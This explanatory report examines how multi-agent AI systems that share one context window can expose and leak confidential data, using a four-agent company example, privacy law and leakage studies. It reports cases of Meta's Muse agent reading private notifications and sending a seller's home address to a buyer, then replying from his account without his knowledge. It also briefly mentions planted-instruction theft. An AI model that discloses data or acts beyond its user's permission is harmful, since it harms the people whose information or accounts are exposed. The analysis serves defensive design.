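# Leakage of sensitive data from context windows shared by several AI agents

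## How several agents come to share one context window

In a multi-agent system, several AI programs, each built around a language model, work on one task and pass their results to one another. In many such systems, the software joins those results into a single text that every agent reads in full. This helps the agents coordinate, but it also exposes the confidential data of different people and organisations to a model that is writing for only one of them, and the model may copy some of that data into a text meant for somebody else. Even without an attacker, a diagnosis from a personnel file can turn up in a letter to a supplier because the same text held both the file and the instructions for the letter.

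### Tokens, windows and agents

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of them a word or part of one. It writes a reply one token at a time, basing each new token on all the text before it, up to a fixed limit. That text is the model's context window. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page for developers who use the company's Claude models, compares the window to a working memory and distinguishes it from the far larger body of text used in training. The window holds the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools the model may use, every earlier message, every attached document, every result that a tool has returned, and the reply itself as the model writes it.

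An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, breaks the loop into three steps: the agent plans how to make progress, acts, and observes the outcome. The model only produces output. A surrounding program, the harness, turns that output into an action, such as a database query, and adds the outcome to the context window as text. So if an agent is asked for one employee's leave dates and the database returns the employee's whole record, the whole record enters the window.

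An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. An agent that books an employee's travel may act for that employee, and one that negotiates a contract acts for the company. When agents with different principals, or from different departments of one company, work on the same task, text from each of them can end up in the same context window.

Earlier messages end up in the context window because a model keeps nothing between calls. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026), a survey of how engineers build agent systems, describes language models as stateless and memory as a component that developers add around them. A conversation looks continuous to the user because a program stores the earlier messages and supplies them again. Microsoft's (2026) guide to storing chat histories describes several ways to do this. In the simplest, the application resends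 the whole list of messages on every call.

For a second agent to build on what the first one found, software has to put the finding into the text that the second agent reads. The facts, results and plans that all the agents need to coordinate are their common state, and the designer of a multi-agent system has to decide how that state gets into each agent's context window.

### The append-only context

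The simplest method is to keep one text and add to the end of it. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *PRISM*, a paper on how to stop agents from leaking passwords and keys, write this design as a formula:

Cₖ = Cₖ₋₁ ‖ oₖ₋₁

Cₖ is the context that agent number k reads, oₖ₋₁ is the output of the agent before it, and the double bar means that the software joins the second text onto the first. C₁, the starting point, holds the task and any background that comes with it. The second agent therefore reads the task and the first agent's output. The fourth reads

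C₄ = C₁ ‖ o₁ ‖ o₂ ‖ o₃

which is everything so far. A running text of this kind, joined from several agents' inputs, outputs and memories and read by each of them in its context window, is a shared context.

The formula adds each agent's whole output to the shared context and never removes any text, so later agents also receive data that an agent came across by accident. Tapwal and colleagues give the example of a team of agents looking for a software fault. One of them opens a configuration file and retrieves a secret key along with the settings. The key has no bearing on the fault, but once it is in the shared context, every later agent reads it. The paper names AutoGen, CAMEL, ChatDev and MetaGPT, well-known frameworks for building such teams, as systems in which one agent's information often joins a growing context that later agents read.

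Some software adds more than an agent's output to the shared history. Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lets one agent hand a conversation over to another. According to UK AISI's *Multi Agent*, the second agent by default reads the full message history, and when it finishes, Inspect adds that agent's internal history to the shared one. Inspect leaves out only the system messages, which hold each agent's standing instructions, because they tend to confuse other agents.

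### Group chats, stores and separate windows

A group chat produces nearly the same result in a different way. An orchestrator, which may be a fixed rule or another agent, decides which agent goes next. In Microsoft's Agent Framework toolkit, each agent in a group chat has its own session, since different types of agent may manage their context differently. But after every turn the orchestrator broadcasts the reply to all the other agents, so that, according to Microsoft's documentation, each agent has the full conversation history before it writes again. For leakage, this amounts to a shared context, because each agent's window contains the same conversation.

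A shared memory store sits outside the agents' context windows. Agents write facts to a database and fetch them when a task calls for them, so each window needs to hold only what its agent has fetched. How much this limits each agent's access depends on what it is allowed to fetch. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) examined data access in five frameworks and found that in AutoGPT, which relies heavily on persistent memory, any step of the work could read any of the data. Without access rules, agents that share a store can read the same data as agents that share a window, but they fetch it in parts.

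The remaining design gives each agent its own window and links the windows by short messages. A lead agent writes a task description, and a subagent does the work and returns the result without the reading and reasoning behind it. OpenAI's Multi-agent feature, available in a test version with GPT-6.2 Astra and several other models, works like this. OpenAI recommends it for work that splits into independent parts, and presents the separate windows as a way to keep unrelated lines of work from interfering with one another. Separate windows can also serve as a defence against leaks. But every subagent can use all the tools the developer has given the lead agent, so two subagents can still open the same file.

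### What the software does by default

Developers can usually choose among these designs, but the defaults differ. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a code library, supports handoffs, in which one agent passes a customer to another, say from a general help desk to refunds. According to OpenAI's *Handoffs*, the new agent receives the entire previous conversation unless the developer supplies a filter, for instance one that removes all tool calls from the history. Version 0.6.0 of the library condensed the history at each handoff by default, and version 0.7.0 made condensing optional again, according to *pypi openai-agents 0.7.0*, a copy of the release notes. Handoffs in the SDK and subagents in OpenAI's Multi-agent feature therefore have opposite defaults.

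LangChain publishes widely used tools for building agents. In its Deep Agents library, a subagent runs in "isolated" mode by default and reads only the task description, according to the documentation. A developer has to select "fork" mode to give it the parent agent's conversation. In these products, delegation, where a subagent does a job and reports back, tends to start with a fresh context window, while a handoff tends to pass along the full context. Docker's *Multi-Agent Systems* makes the same distinction. A company that chooses handoffs because they suit its workflow therefore also gets a shared context, whether or not it considered confidentiality.

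### Why designers share so much

The usual argument for sharing context is that agents without it produce work that doesn't fit together. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, an essay from the company behind the coding agent Devin, Yan (2025) imagines two subagents building a copy of the video game Flappy Bird. One misreads its share of the job and draws a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. The other makes a bird that moves nothing like the original. A final agent then has to combine the two. In Yan's view, giving both subagents the original task would not be enough, because a real task usually comes out of a long exchange with many tool results, and any detail in it might change what the task means. Even if both subagents had that full history, neither could account for the choices the other was making while they worked in parallel. Yan advises sharing full traces, the complete records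 of what each agent did, and preferring a single agent with one continuous context wherever that is enough.

There is some wider evidence that coordination is a weak point. The publisher O'Reilly cites an analysis by Cemri and colleagues of more than 1,600 annotated runs of multi-agent systems, which attributed 36% of the failures to misalignment, meaning agents working at cross purposes. That figure does not measure how many of those failures a longer shared text would have prevented.

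A summary would save space, but the person or model writing it has to guess which details later agents will need. Wibowo and Polyzos warn that condensing a conversation can drop subtle safety constraints, and that cutting off its oldest part can lose facts such as a user's medical allergies. Yan suggested using a separate model to compress the history into key details, events and decisions, but conceded that this is hard to get right. Cognition, Yan's company, had trained a small model for the purpose. Agents that get different summaries may also act differently. "Legal agrees to the new date" and "legal agrees to the new date if the penalty clause stays" are both fair summaries of one memo, but an agent working from the first could write a letter that an agent working from the second would not.

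The need to summarise has shrunk as context windows have grown. Early language models could take in very little text at a time, according to Google Cloud's *Long context*, whereas Gemini's standard window is now one million tokens. Anthropic lists the same size for Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* specification gives a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens is roughly 2,500 pages, which would hold most office tasks several times over.

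Sharing can also cost less. Bengre and Curme (2026), in *Organizing Context in a Multi-Agent Harness*, explain that LangChain added the fork mode because subagents with fresh windows were liable to repeat work, such as reading files that the lead agent had already read. A forked subagent avoids this repetition and also benefits from prompt caching, in which the provider reuses its earlier processing of the opening stretch of a text and charges less for it.

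Filling a context window still has drawbacks. Anthropic warns of "context rot", a decline in accuracy and recall as the number of tokens grows, and recommends compaction, or automatic summarising, for conversations that approach the limit. In one worked example from LangChain, a design that sends parts of a question to separate agents processes about 9,000 tokens, against about 15,000 for one that lets material accumulate in a single window. Yan's advice had also become more specific by April 2026. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) still recommends sharing as much context as possible, and passing on a copy of the whole context when one model consults a stronger one. But Cognition had found that an agent reviewing code did best when it shared no context beforehand with the agent that wrote the code.

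Bengre and Curme similarly say that an agent continuing another's work benefits from the full history, while one that checks the work or answers a self-contained question mostly does not. That seems right, so the engineering case for a shared context is good for some tasks and weak for others. That case rests on coherence, speed and cost, and it does not settle whether each agent should be reading the data.

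### A company with four agents

The example from here on is an imaginary company that runs four agents on one append-only context. They handle personnel, legal affairs, finance and supplier correspondence, and run in that order. The company wants to postpone a delivery of machine parts until the engineer who installs them is back from sick leave. The first three agents check whether and when this is possible, and the fourth writes to the supplier, an outside firm. Each agent adds 3,000 tokens to the shared context, and those tokens include five sensitive values.

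| Agent | What the task needs from it | Sensitive values that come along |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel | The earliest date for installation | The engineer's diagnosis, home address, salary, bank account number and a written warning |
| Legal | Whether the contract allows a delay | The sum the company would accept to settle a dispute with the supplier, a weak clause in its own case, a witness's name, a planned filing date and the lawyers' fee |
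| Finance | Whether payment can wait | The highest price the company would pay for the parts, its cash balance, its credit limit, its profit margin and a banking password |
| Supplier correspondence | The order number and the supplier's address | A rival supplier's name, the rival's quoted price, a discount from a third firm, the date of a planned change of supplier and the password to an ordering website |

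All four agents act for the company, but not all of the data is about the company. The diagnosis is about the engineer, and the quoted price came from a rival firm that presumably did not expect its competitor to read it.

The example is a little ahead of common practice. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups. As of mid-2026, they had not seen organisations deliberately connect agents across several business functions, though they thought doing so would bring efficiencies later. But the components of the example are already in use. Coding agents start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel, and some customer-service systems have a routing agent that passes each query to a specialist with the full original context.

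The fourth agent starts by reading the task and 9,000 tokens from the other three. It then opens the supplier's file, which adds 3,000 more. To write its letter, it needs only an order number, an address, a new delivery date and the fact that legal and finance have agreed. These four items make up all the common state. But its window now contains twenty sensitive values and 12,000 tokens in total, which is just over one per cent of a million-token window, so nobody needs to cut anything to save space.

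## What counts as a leak between parties

The supplier agent already has the engineer's diagnosis in its context window when it starts its letter. Nobody outside the company has seen the diagnosis, and the finished letter may well contain only the order number and a new date. Whether a leak has already happened depends on how the word is defined, and people use it for quite different events.

### Exposure, leak and harm

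Exposure occurs when an agent reads text containing sensitive information it does not need. The diagnosis is exposed as soon as it enters the supplier agent's context window. A leak occurs when sensitive information, stated or inferable, reaches a party not entitled to it. A party is a person or an organisation, so an agent matters only through the people it acts for and the people who read what it writes. If the agent explains the delay by mentioning the engineer's heart attack, the diagnosis leaks when the supplier receives the letter. Harm is what someone suffers as a result. For example, the supplier's sales manager might tell another firm, which then decides not to offer the engineer a job.

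Exposure, leaks and harm do not always occur together. If the supplier agent leaves the diagnosis out of its letter, there was exposure but no leak. If the letter includes the diagnosis but the clerk who opens it forgets it at once, the leak does no harm. Exposure alone can also cause harm. Suppose a fifth agent, which ranks staff for promotion, reads the diagnosis in the shared context and ranks the engineer lower because of it. The engineer is worse off even though no person has learned the diagnosis.

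A leak can even happen without exposure. An agent negotiating the price of the parts has to know the most the company would pay. Because the agent needs that figure, it is not exposed, but it leaks if the agent gives it to the supplier. Removing unneeded data from the context window would not prevent this.

Exposure matters partly because it is hard to reverse. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, says that an agent given access to a user's credit card takes in the whole transaction history within seconds, and that withdrawing the access later does not bring the data back (quoted in Sataua, 2026, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*). Logs add more copies. According to guidelines from Spain's data-protection authority, a language model that serves several tasks can accumulate logs of the prompts from all of them, sometimes on an outside company's computers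 (AEPD, 2026, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*).

A real case involving Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, comes close to pure exposure. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes a Meta employee whose Muse reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. She had not knowingly given the agent access to other apps. A colleague found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. A Meta spokesperson replied that Android users have to opt in to such access (cited in Ma, *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*, 2026). The reminder went only to the employee, so no other user learned anything from it, but she objected to the agent having read the message at all.

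### Contextual integrity

The definition of a leak depends heavily on the word "entitled". Contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed in the 2000s, offers one way to define it. The theory holds that a flow of information violates privacy when it goes against the norms of the setting the information came from, so there is no fixed list of private facts. For example, a doctor can properly share a diagnosis with a patient, and an employee can properly share one with a personnel office, but the same diagnosis would be inappropriate in a letter about machine parts.

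The theory describes any flow by its sender, recipient, subject (the person the information is about), type of information, and terms of transmission (the conditions on which one party passes it to another). Two flows of the same diagnosis compare as follows.

| | The engineer reports sick | The supplier agent writes its letter |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The engineer | The company |
| Recipient | The personnel office | The supplier |
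| Subject | The engineer | The engineer |
| Type of information | Health | Health |
| Terms of transmission | In confidence, to arrange sick leave | None that the engineer agreed to |

A change in one row can change the verdict. If the engineer had asked the company to explain the absence to the supplier, the terms would be different and the letter would leak nothing. A manager's instruction to the agent would not have the same effect, so an agent can follow its principal's orders exactly and still leak someone else's information.

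*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026), a benchmark for agent systems with several users, reduces the theory to two questions about each piece of information: does the task need it, and which users may have it? The task needs the new delivery date, and the supplier may have it. Neither is true of the diagnosis. A bargaining agent needs the company's top price, but the supplier must not have it. The supplier may see its own bank details, but a letter about a delivery doesn't need them. A filter that checked only relevance could therefore let the top price through. One that checked only access rights would block the price but let irrelevant information, such as the bank details, into the letter.

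Researchers have begun to use the theory as a guide for building agents as well as for testing them. In Google Research's *Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security*, Eugene Bagdasarian, who also worked on *PiSAs*, and Marco Gruteser argue that an agent has to understand the norms of each context and be constrained by them. The theory assumes, however, that people already share these norms. Doctors have had a long time to work out what they may tell a patient's employer, but hardly any custom exists for software that reads a personnel file and writes to a supplier in the same minute. The developer has to decide what it may disclose, and two sensible developers could decide differently.

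The theory also grew out of concern for personal information, but many of the values in the example are business secrets. It applies to these fairly well if we treat the company as the subject and its contracts as the source of the norms. The company's lawyers and managers may then properly know what sum it would accept to settle its dispute, while the supplier, its opponent, plainly may not.

### Data minimisation in law

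When the data is personal, the law partly determines what counts as a leak. Article 5 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing, a rule known as data minimisation. Processing covers nearly anything an organisation does with data, including storing and consulting it. The same article bars an organisation from collecting data for one purpose and then using it for an incompatible one.

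Article 25 turns the principle into a duty for whoever designs the system. By default, an organisation may process only the personal data needed for each specific purpose. This limit covers the amount of data, the extent of processing, the storage period and accessibility. An append-only context has roughly the opposite default, because it makes everything in the personnel agent's output accessible to every agent that runs later. The company would probably struggle to justify this for the diagnosis. Since the GDPR governs processing, and not only disclosure, the company may be in breach before the supplier agent writes anything.

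The United States has no general law of this kind, but its health-privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) contain a "minimum necessary" standard. Health-care providers and insurers must make reasonable efforts to use, disclose or request only the health information they need for the purpose. The standard also applies within an organisation, so a hospital must work out which staff need access to which categories of information. It does not apply when one provider discloses information to another for treatment. This exception resembles Yan's argument for giving agents the full history, since a doctor cannot always tell beforehand which details will matter.

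Only six of the twenty sensitive values in the example are clearly personal data under the GDPR: the five about the engineer, and the witness's name. Protection for the prices, passwords and legal weaknesses depends on contracts and other branches of law. HIPAA would not protect even the diagnosis, because a company that buys machine parts is neither a health-care provider nor an insurer.

The AEPD illustrates data minimisation for agents with an organisation that wants to know whether one employee is on the guest list for an event. The organisation could download the list, which would mean processing every other guest's data, or it could ask the organiser about that one person. The AEPD adds that the choice is the same whether a human or an agent does the checking, and that it depends on the design of the process and the instructions. In the delivery example, the supplier agent could get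 a date from the personnel agent without reading the file.

The AEPD takes a similar view of memory in its guidelines. An organisation can put everything into a single store and leave the agents to control which data they use, or it can divide memory by purpose, case and user. The AEPD accepts compromises between these extremes, but it wants separation at least between different purposes, so that a password supplied for one is not available in another. It lists poor separation of memory among the threats that arise from authorised processing, so a leak does not require an intruder. It also says that such problems are not inherent in agents, and that a well-designed agent could reduce the amount of data an organisation processes.

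The ICO (2026), Britain's data protection regulator, announced in January that it would monitor agents throughout the year and work with developers to make sure they knew what the law required. Its accompanying report is not formal guidance, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*. In it, the ICO warns of agents that process more personal information than their instructions require, systems connected to databases they don't need for their tasks, and organisations that may define purposes too broadly in order to accommodate open-ended tasks.

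That last warning matters for teams of agents because what is "necessary" depends on how one states the purpose. A company could argue that nearly everything in the shared context has some bearing on "deal with the late delivery", whereas "tell the supplier the new date" needs only the four items of common state. Minimisation therefore limits what goes into a shared context only if somebody defines a purpose for each agent rather than a single purpose for the whole team.

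96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy* reports that Montana's attorney general is leading a multistate investigation amid worries that Muse reads emails and texts without permission. In this report's terms, that worry is about exposure, whether or not any of the data later reaches an outsider.

### Leaks with other causes

In the kind of leak discussed here, data enters the context window during ordinary work, and the model reproduces it in a text for someone else, although nobody tried to extract it. The same data could reach that recipient in other ways, which call for different remedies.

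A model can sometimes recall passages from its training data. This information is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so the model can reveal it even when the window holds only a short question. Keeping the personnel file out of the supplier agent's window would reliably prevent the agent from copying a diagnosis out of the file, but the agent could still repeat the diagnosis if the model had memorised it from a website.

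Theft by planted instructions requires an attacker, who hides a command in an email or web page for an agent to read. The stolen data may come from the same shared context as an accidental leak, and the outgoing text may look the same. But a defence that scans for hostile commands cannot catch an accidental leak when the context window contains no such commands.

Some surveys leave little room for accidental leaks. *Navigating the Risks* (Gan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) sorts threats to agents by whether they come from bad inputs, flaws in the model, or both. It lists planted instructions under bad inputs and memorised training data under model flaws, where the inputs are harmless. It puts privacy leakage in the combined class, which it defines by an attacker who designs inputs to exploit the model's weaknesses. A supplier agent that mentions a diagnosis unprompted does not fit that definition.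 The leak belongs with the model flaws, though the designer who put the diagnosis in the agent's context window shares the blame.

Ordinary software faults can also show one user another's data. In March 2023, a bug in an open-source library caused the program around ChatGPT's model to fetch the wrong records, and some users saw the titles of other people's conversations. Features for sharing conversations carry a related risk. In October 2026, Meta suspended one in Muse after researchers had accessed 6,800 conversations, including internal company documents (Washenko, 2026, *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed*). Better judgement by the model would not have helped in either case.

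It can be difficult to tell from a message alone which of these has happened, or whether anything has leaked. One Meta employee was chatting with Muse about fishing weather when it mentioned two bank balances, $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He had never discussed banking with it and feared that the figures belonged to someone else. Reuters reports that other staff received messages about childcare requests and product orders they had not made, and that some suspected Muse was mixing up accounts. A member of Meta's AI team attributed the messages to hallucination, meaning the model had made up the details, and Ma treats this as confirmed. If so, there was no leak. An exact balance looks the same whether it is leaked or invented, and only tracing its source can show which it is. This is one reason researchers often test for leaks with values they have planted themselves.

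### Borderline cases

Suppose the supplier agent reads the diagnosis, leaves it out of the letter and finishes. Only agents of one company have handled the diagnosis. It has been exposed, but it leaks only if it reaches a person, even a colleague, who is not allowed to see it. If a purchasing clerk opens the agent's transcript to check the letter and finds the diagnosis, it has leaked, because working for the same company does not entitle a clerk to read medical files. Gupta and colleagues also count as a leak information that passes between users inside a system, through messages or shared memory, as well as information the system sends out.

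The outside company that runs the language model is also a party, and it receives the whole shared context. The AEPD would normally regard it as a processor, a firm that handles personal data on another's behalf, so the transfer is not in itself a leak if the contract and the law allow it. If the company also used the text to retrain its models, that separate use would need its own legal basis.

A summary can imply a diagnosis without naming it. Suppose the supplier agent writes, "Our engineer is back on 14 May but cannot work near strong magnets." Many readers would guess that the engineer has a pacemaker. The definition covers information that a recipient can infer, so this counts as a leak of the diagnosis even though a search for the word "pacemaker" would find nothing. The ICO raises a similar concern when it lists the unintended inference of special category data, the legal term for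 health and other especially sensitive information. The boundary is vague. "Our engineer is on leave" also makes illness seem slightly more likely, but it would be silly to call that a leak. How much a sentence reveals depends on what its reader already knows, which the agent usually cannot see.

In the last case, the recipient was plausible, but the data's owner had not agreed to share it. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Associated Press, 2026) describes how Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace as an experiment. Muse agreed on a price with a buyer and sent him Robb's home address. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 in the evening and messaged several times. At 9:27 Muse answered "Yep I'm here!" from Robb's account, though Robb knew nothing of the visit.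 According to a message from Muse described in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026), the buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.

This leak involved one agent and one principal, so a shared context was not the cause. It is a useful test of the definition because the answer to both questions in *PiSAs* seems to be yes. A pickup needs an address, and sellers routinely give theirs to a buyer who has agreed a price. On Robb's account, the disclosure violated the terms of transmission, because a seller decides for himself when a stranger learns where he lives. So deciding whether a recipient may have something has to include checking whether the owner's permission is needed on this occasion and whether the owner has given it.

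Whether Robb gave permission is disputed. He had entered the address as the pickup location, but he says he never allowed Muse to share it with potential buyers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. Naming a pickup location arguably implies some willingness to disclose it. David Singleton, who works on Muse at Meta, said that in similar earlier cases his team had looked into, Muse had consistently followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. Robb denies that this happened in his case. Muse later wrote "I never asked for consent", but this is weak evidence, since a language model can produce a fluent confession without any reliable record of what it did. A log of the approvals Muse requested would be much better evidence. If the log showed that Robb had approved the pickup, the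 same message would have been an ordinary part of a sale.

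## How pooling concentrates sensitive data

A shared context contains the union of what its contributors know, but a text based on all of it may properly go only to the intersection of their permitted audiences. A union holds everything that is in at least one of several sets, and an intersection holds only what is in every one of them. If Kᵢ stands for what agent number i contributes, and A(v) for the parties who may receive the value v, then

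contents = K₁ ∪ K₂ ∪ … ∪ Kₙ

audience = the parties who are in A(v) for every v in the contents

Each new agent can add to the contents but cannot enlarge the audience. In the company with four agents, one value from each agent might have these audiences.

| Sensitive value | Who may properly receive it |
|---|---|
| The engineer's diagnosis | The engineer and the personnel office |
| The sum the company would accept to settle its dispute | The company's lawyers and directors |
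| The highest price it would pay for the parts | Finance staff, purchasing staff and directors |
| The rival supplier's quoted price | Purchasing staff, directors and the rival |

Nobody appears in all four rows. The directors come closest, but they have no legitimate reason to read the engineer's medical details. The audience is already empty after the second agent, because nobody who may see the diagnosis may also know the settlement sum.

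Some letters are still proper. For example, the supplier may receive "The new delivery date is 14 May", which contains none of the sensitive values. The intersection is the set of readers to whom an agent could send its entire context window without checking it first. A text to anyone else is safe only if the model leaves out everything that reader isn't allowed to see.

Each sensitive value in the supplier agent's context is one more that it has to leave out of its letter. Its own window contains five such values, and the shared context contains twenty. Suppose each value had a 1% chance of appearing in the letter, independently of the others. The chance of at least one appearing would be 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%, with the agent's own window and 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, with the shared context. The 1% is invented, and real values would not be independent, since a letter that mentions the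 illness is more likely to mention the sick leave too.

Pooling also copies data without the access rules that protected it. A personnel database can refuse a request from the finance department, but once the personnel agent has copied a record into the shared context, the finance agent can read it there without going through the database. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, point out that the markers separating instructions, requests and retrieved documents in a window are themselves tokens, so the window holds no tamper-proof record of where a passage came from. Their main concern is an attacker who forges instructions, but without a reliable record of a passage's origin, a model also lacks a reliable record of who should see it.

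### Counting the exposures

One simple way to measure the concentration is to count each sensitive value once for every agent whose context window contains it. If four agents have separate windows, each with its own five values, the count is 4 × 5 = 20. If all four read a shared context containing all twenty values, the count is 4 × 20 = 80. In general, for n agents with m values each, the count is nm with separate windows and n × nm = n²m with a shared one.

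In an append-only context, the personnel agent runs before the others have written anything, so on a single pass the four agents read 5, 10, 15 and 20 values, or 50 pairs in all. In general, one pass produces mn(n + 1)/2 pairs. The count reaches 80 once every agent has run again, for instance because the supplier replies with a different date and the company has to repeat its checks. It also reaches 80 in a group chat that broadcasts every reply.

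| Number of agents, five values each | Separate windows | Shared context, one pass | Shared context, all agents read everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| 4 | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| 10 | 50 | 275 | 500 |

Sixty of the eighty pairs exist only because of pooling. None of them helps with the task, since the four items of common state are not among the twenty values, but some are more dangerous than others. The personnel agent probably does little damage by reading the company's credit limit, as long as it writes only to the personnel office. Fifteen of the sixty pairs are the most pressing concern because they belong to the supplier agent, whose text leaves the company. The count therefore measures opportunities for a leak, not how many leaks will occur.

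### Values that outlast their purpose

The personnel agent needs the engineer's file only briefly, to find a return date, but in an append-only context the file stays until the supplier agent has written its letter. Suppose each of the four agents makes ten calls, and the software resends the whole history with every call. If the file arrives in response to the first call, the other 39 calls all send the diagnosis to the model. A log of complete requests would contain 39 copies, and deleting the original conversation would not remove them.

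*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) lists many other places where copies can collect. The paper, a response to a request for information from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), catalogues 193 threats in nine categories. Saved sessions can hold personnel and finance records together, so a user who resumes work at home may bring both onto a personal device. Caches can keep finished answers after the user has logged out. To support an "undo" button, software has to keep data that the user thought was deleted.

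Two entries in the catalogue directly concern shared contexts. One describes a conversation history that collects data from several agents, some of which a later agent may reproduce in its text through "probabilistic recall". The other describes the same risk in context windows that developers enlarge to hold shared state. The catalogue uses "probabilistic recall" for two different processes. In one, a model reproduces something from its context window as it generates tokens. In the other, a search tool retrieves passages with a similar meaning, so a query about third-quarter revenue also returns plans for third-quarter layoffs.

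Shared context can also contain reasoning traces, the notes a model writes while working out an answer. When one agent's trace becomes another agent's input, the second agent receives everything the first considered, and logging the second agent's work creates another copy. An agent that searches shared memory for an example of good reasoning may retrieve the private case that the reasoning was about. If software merges several traces into one summary for all agents, the summary may keep sensitive details from each. Those details can then remain stored after the software deletes the longer traces.

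These threats are all hypotheses. Nguyen and colleagues had generative AI draft about 1,700 candidate threats from a long technical description of agent systems, and a professional with a certification from the chip maker NVIDIA reviewed the results. The researchers did not measure how often any of the threats leads to a leak, and many of the threats require an attacker to get hold of the logs. However, a developer can inspect a given program to see whether it logs its requests or stores its summaries.

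The paper also scores 16 security frameworks, which are published guidance for finding and controlling risks, against each threat on a three-point scale. The expected average was at least 2. Frameworks scored lowest on non-determinism, a system's tendency to behave differently on the same input, with a mean of 1.231, and next lowest on data leakage, with 1.340. The leakage category is broad and includes, for example, timing signals from shared hardware, so the score does not measure shared contexts specifically. But a company that follows one of these frameworks may find little guidance on what its agents should be allowed to read.

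### Harmless facts that reveal something together

The twenty values counted so far are sensitive by themselves. Pooling also brings together facts that are harmless until somebody combines them. Suppose the personnel agent notes that only one employee is certified to install the new machine. The supplier's file shows that installation has moved from March to mid-May, and the finance agent lists a payment from the company's sick-pay insurer for the same weeks. Together, these facts show that the certified employee has been ill for about two months. Software that deleted all twenty values from the context would not prevent this inference.

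The number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of facts in a window. Ten harmless facts make 45 pairs. If four agents from different departments each contribute ten such facts, there are 780 pairs, 600 of which join facts from two departments. Almost all of these pairs reveal nothing, but probably nobody has checked them.

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested this kind of inference, which they call compositional privacy leakage. They wrote 119 scenarios in which several agents each hold one table, and no single table reveals the secret. In one scenario, the first table matches customer numbers to names, the second lists purchases and the third lists insurance claims. Together, the tables show that a customer named John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, bought a blood-pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, which suggests he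 is worried about his heart.

A questioning agent asks the others for information one at a time and tries to infer the secret, while each answering agent decides whether to reply or refuse. The researchers gave the questioner a correct plan for combining the answers, so the results are something like an upper limit on leakage; a casual questioner would first have to think of the plan. The answering agents used one of three models from 2025. When they simply reasoned step by step about their own table, they fully prevented the sensitive inference in 31.1% of cases with Qwen3-32B, 34.1% with Gemini-2.5-pro and 70.5% with GPT-5.

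The study also included harmless combinations that ought to succeed, because linking records is often useful. Comparing these with the sensitive combinations makes the two weaker models look worse than their blocking rates suggest. With Qwen3-32B, the questioner succeeded in 68.9% of the harmless cases and learned at least part of the secret in 68.9% of the sensitive ones. With Gemini-2.5-pro, both figures were 65.9%. These agents refused some questions, but their refusals did not distinguish dangerous combinations from useful ones. GPT-5 did distinguish them to some extent, with 63.6% for harmless cases and 29.5% for sensitive ones, so more recent models may well do better still.

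An agent with one table has trouble here because it can't see what its answer will be combined with. In one defence that Patil and colleagues tried, the agents kept their tables private but pooled their records of questions and answers, and any agent could veto a reply. Blocking rose to between 86.5% and 89.9%, depending on the model. So some sharing can help agents notice a leak in progress, and separate windows alone don't prevent this kind of inference.

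The agents in this study were separate, so its percentages are not leak rates for a shared context. In a shared context, a questioner doesn't need to gather data from separate agents, because all the tables are already in the context window of a model that is about to write to someone.

### How secrets travel down a chain

*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) mathematically models agents that work in sequence. Each agent i has a secret Sᵢ and writes an output Oᵢ, using its secret, the previous agent's output and its other inputs. The paper measures leakage by mutual information, I(O; S), the amount by which reading O reduces uncertainty about S. It is zero if the output reveals nothing about the secret.

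Suppose each agent's output reveals at most a small amount ε about that agent's own secret. The authors ask how much the last output can reveal about all the secrets together, and they prove that

I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) ≤ (2ᴺ − 1)ε

For four agents the limit is 15ε, and for ten it is 1,023ε. The paper calls this an amplification effect, in which small leaks early in the chain grow exponentially.

The formula is only an upper bound, though, and the paper's own assumptions allow a much lower one. The secrets are independent of one another, and earlier secrets can reach the last output only through the second-to-last agent's output. The last output reveals at most ε about the last agent's own secret, plus at most what the previous output revealed about the earlier secrets, because the last agent cannot pass on more than it received. The same reasoning applies to each earlier output, so the total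 is at most Nε, which is 4ε for four agents instead of 15ε. Leakage that adds up this way is still a reason not to judge a system by its agents one at a time, but the theorem is not evidence that leakage grows exponentially.

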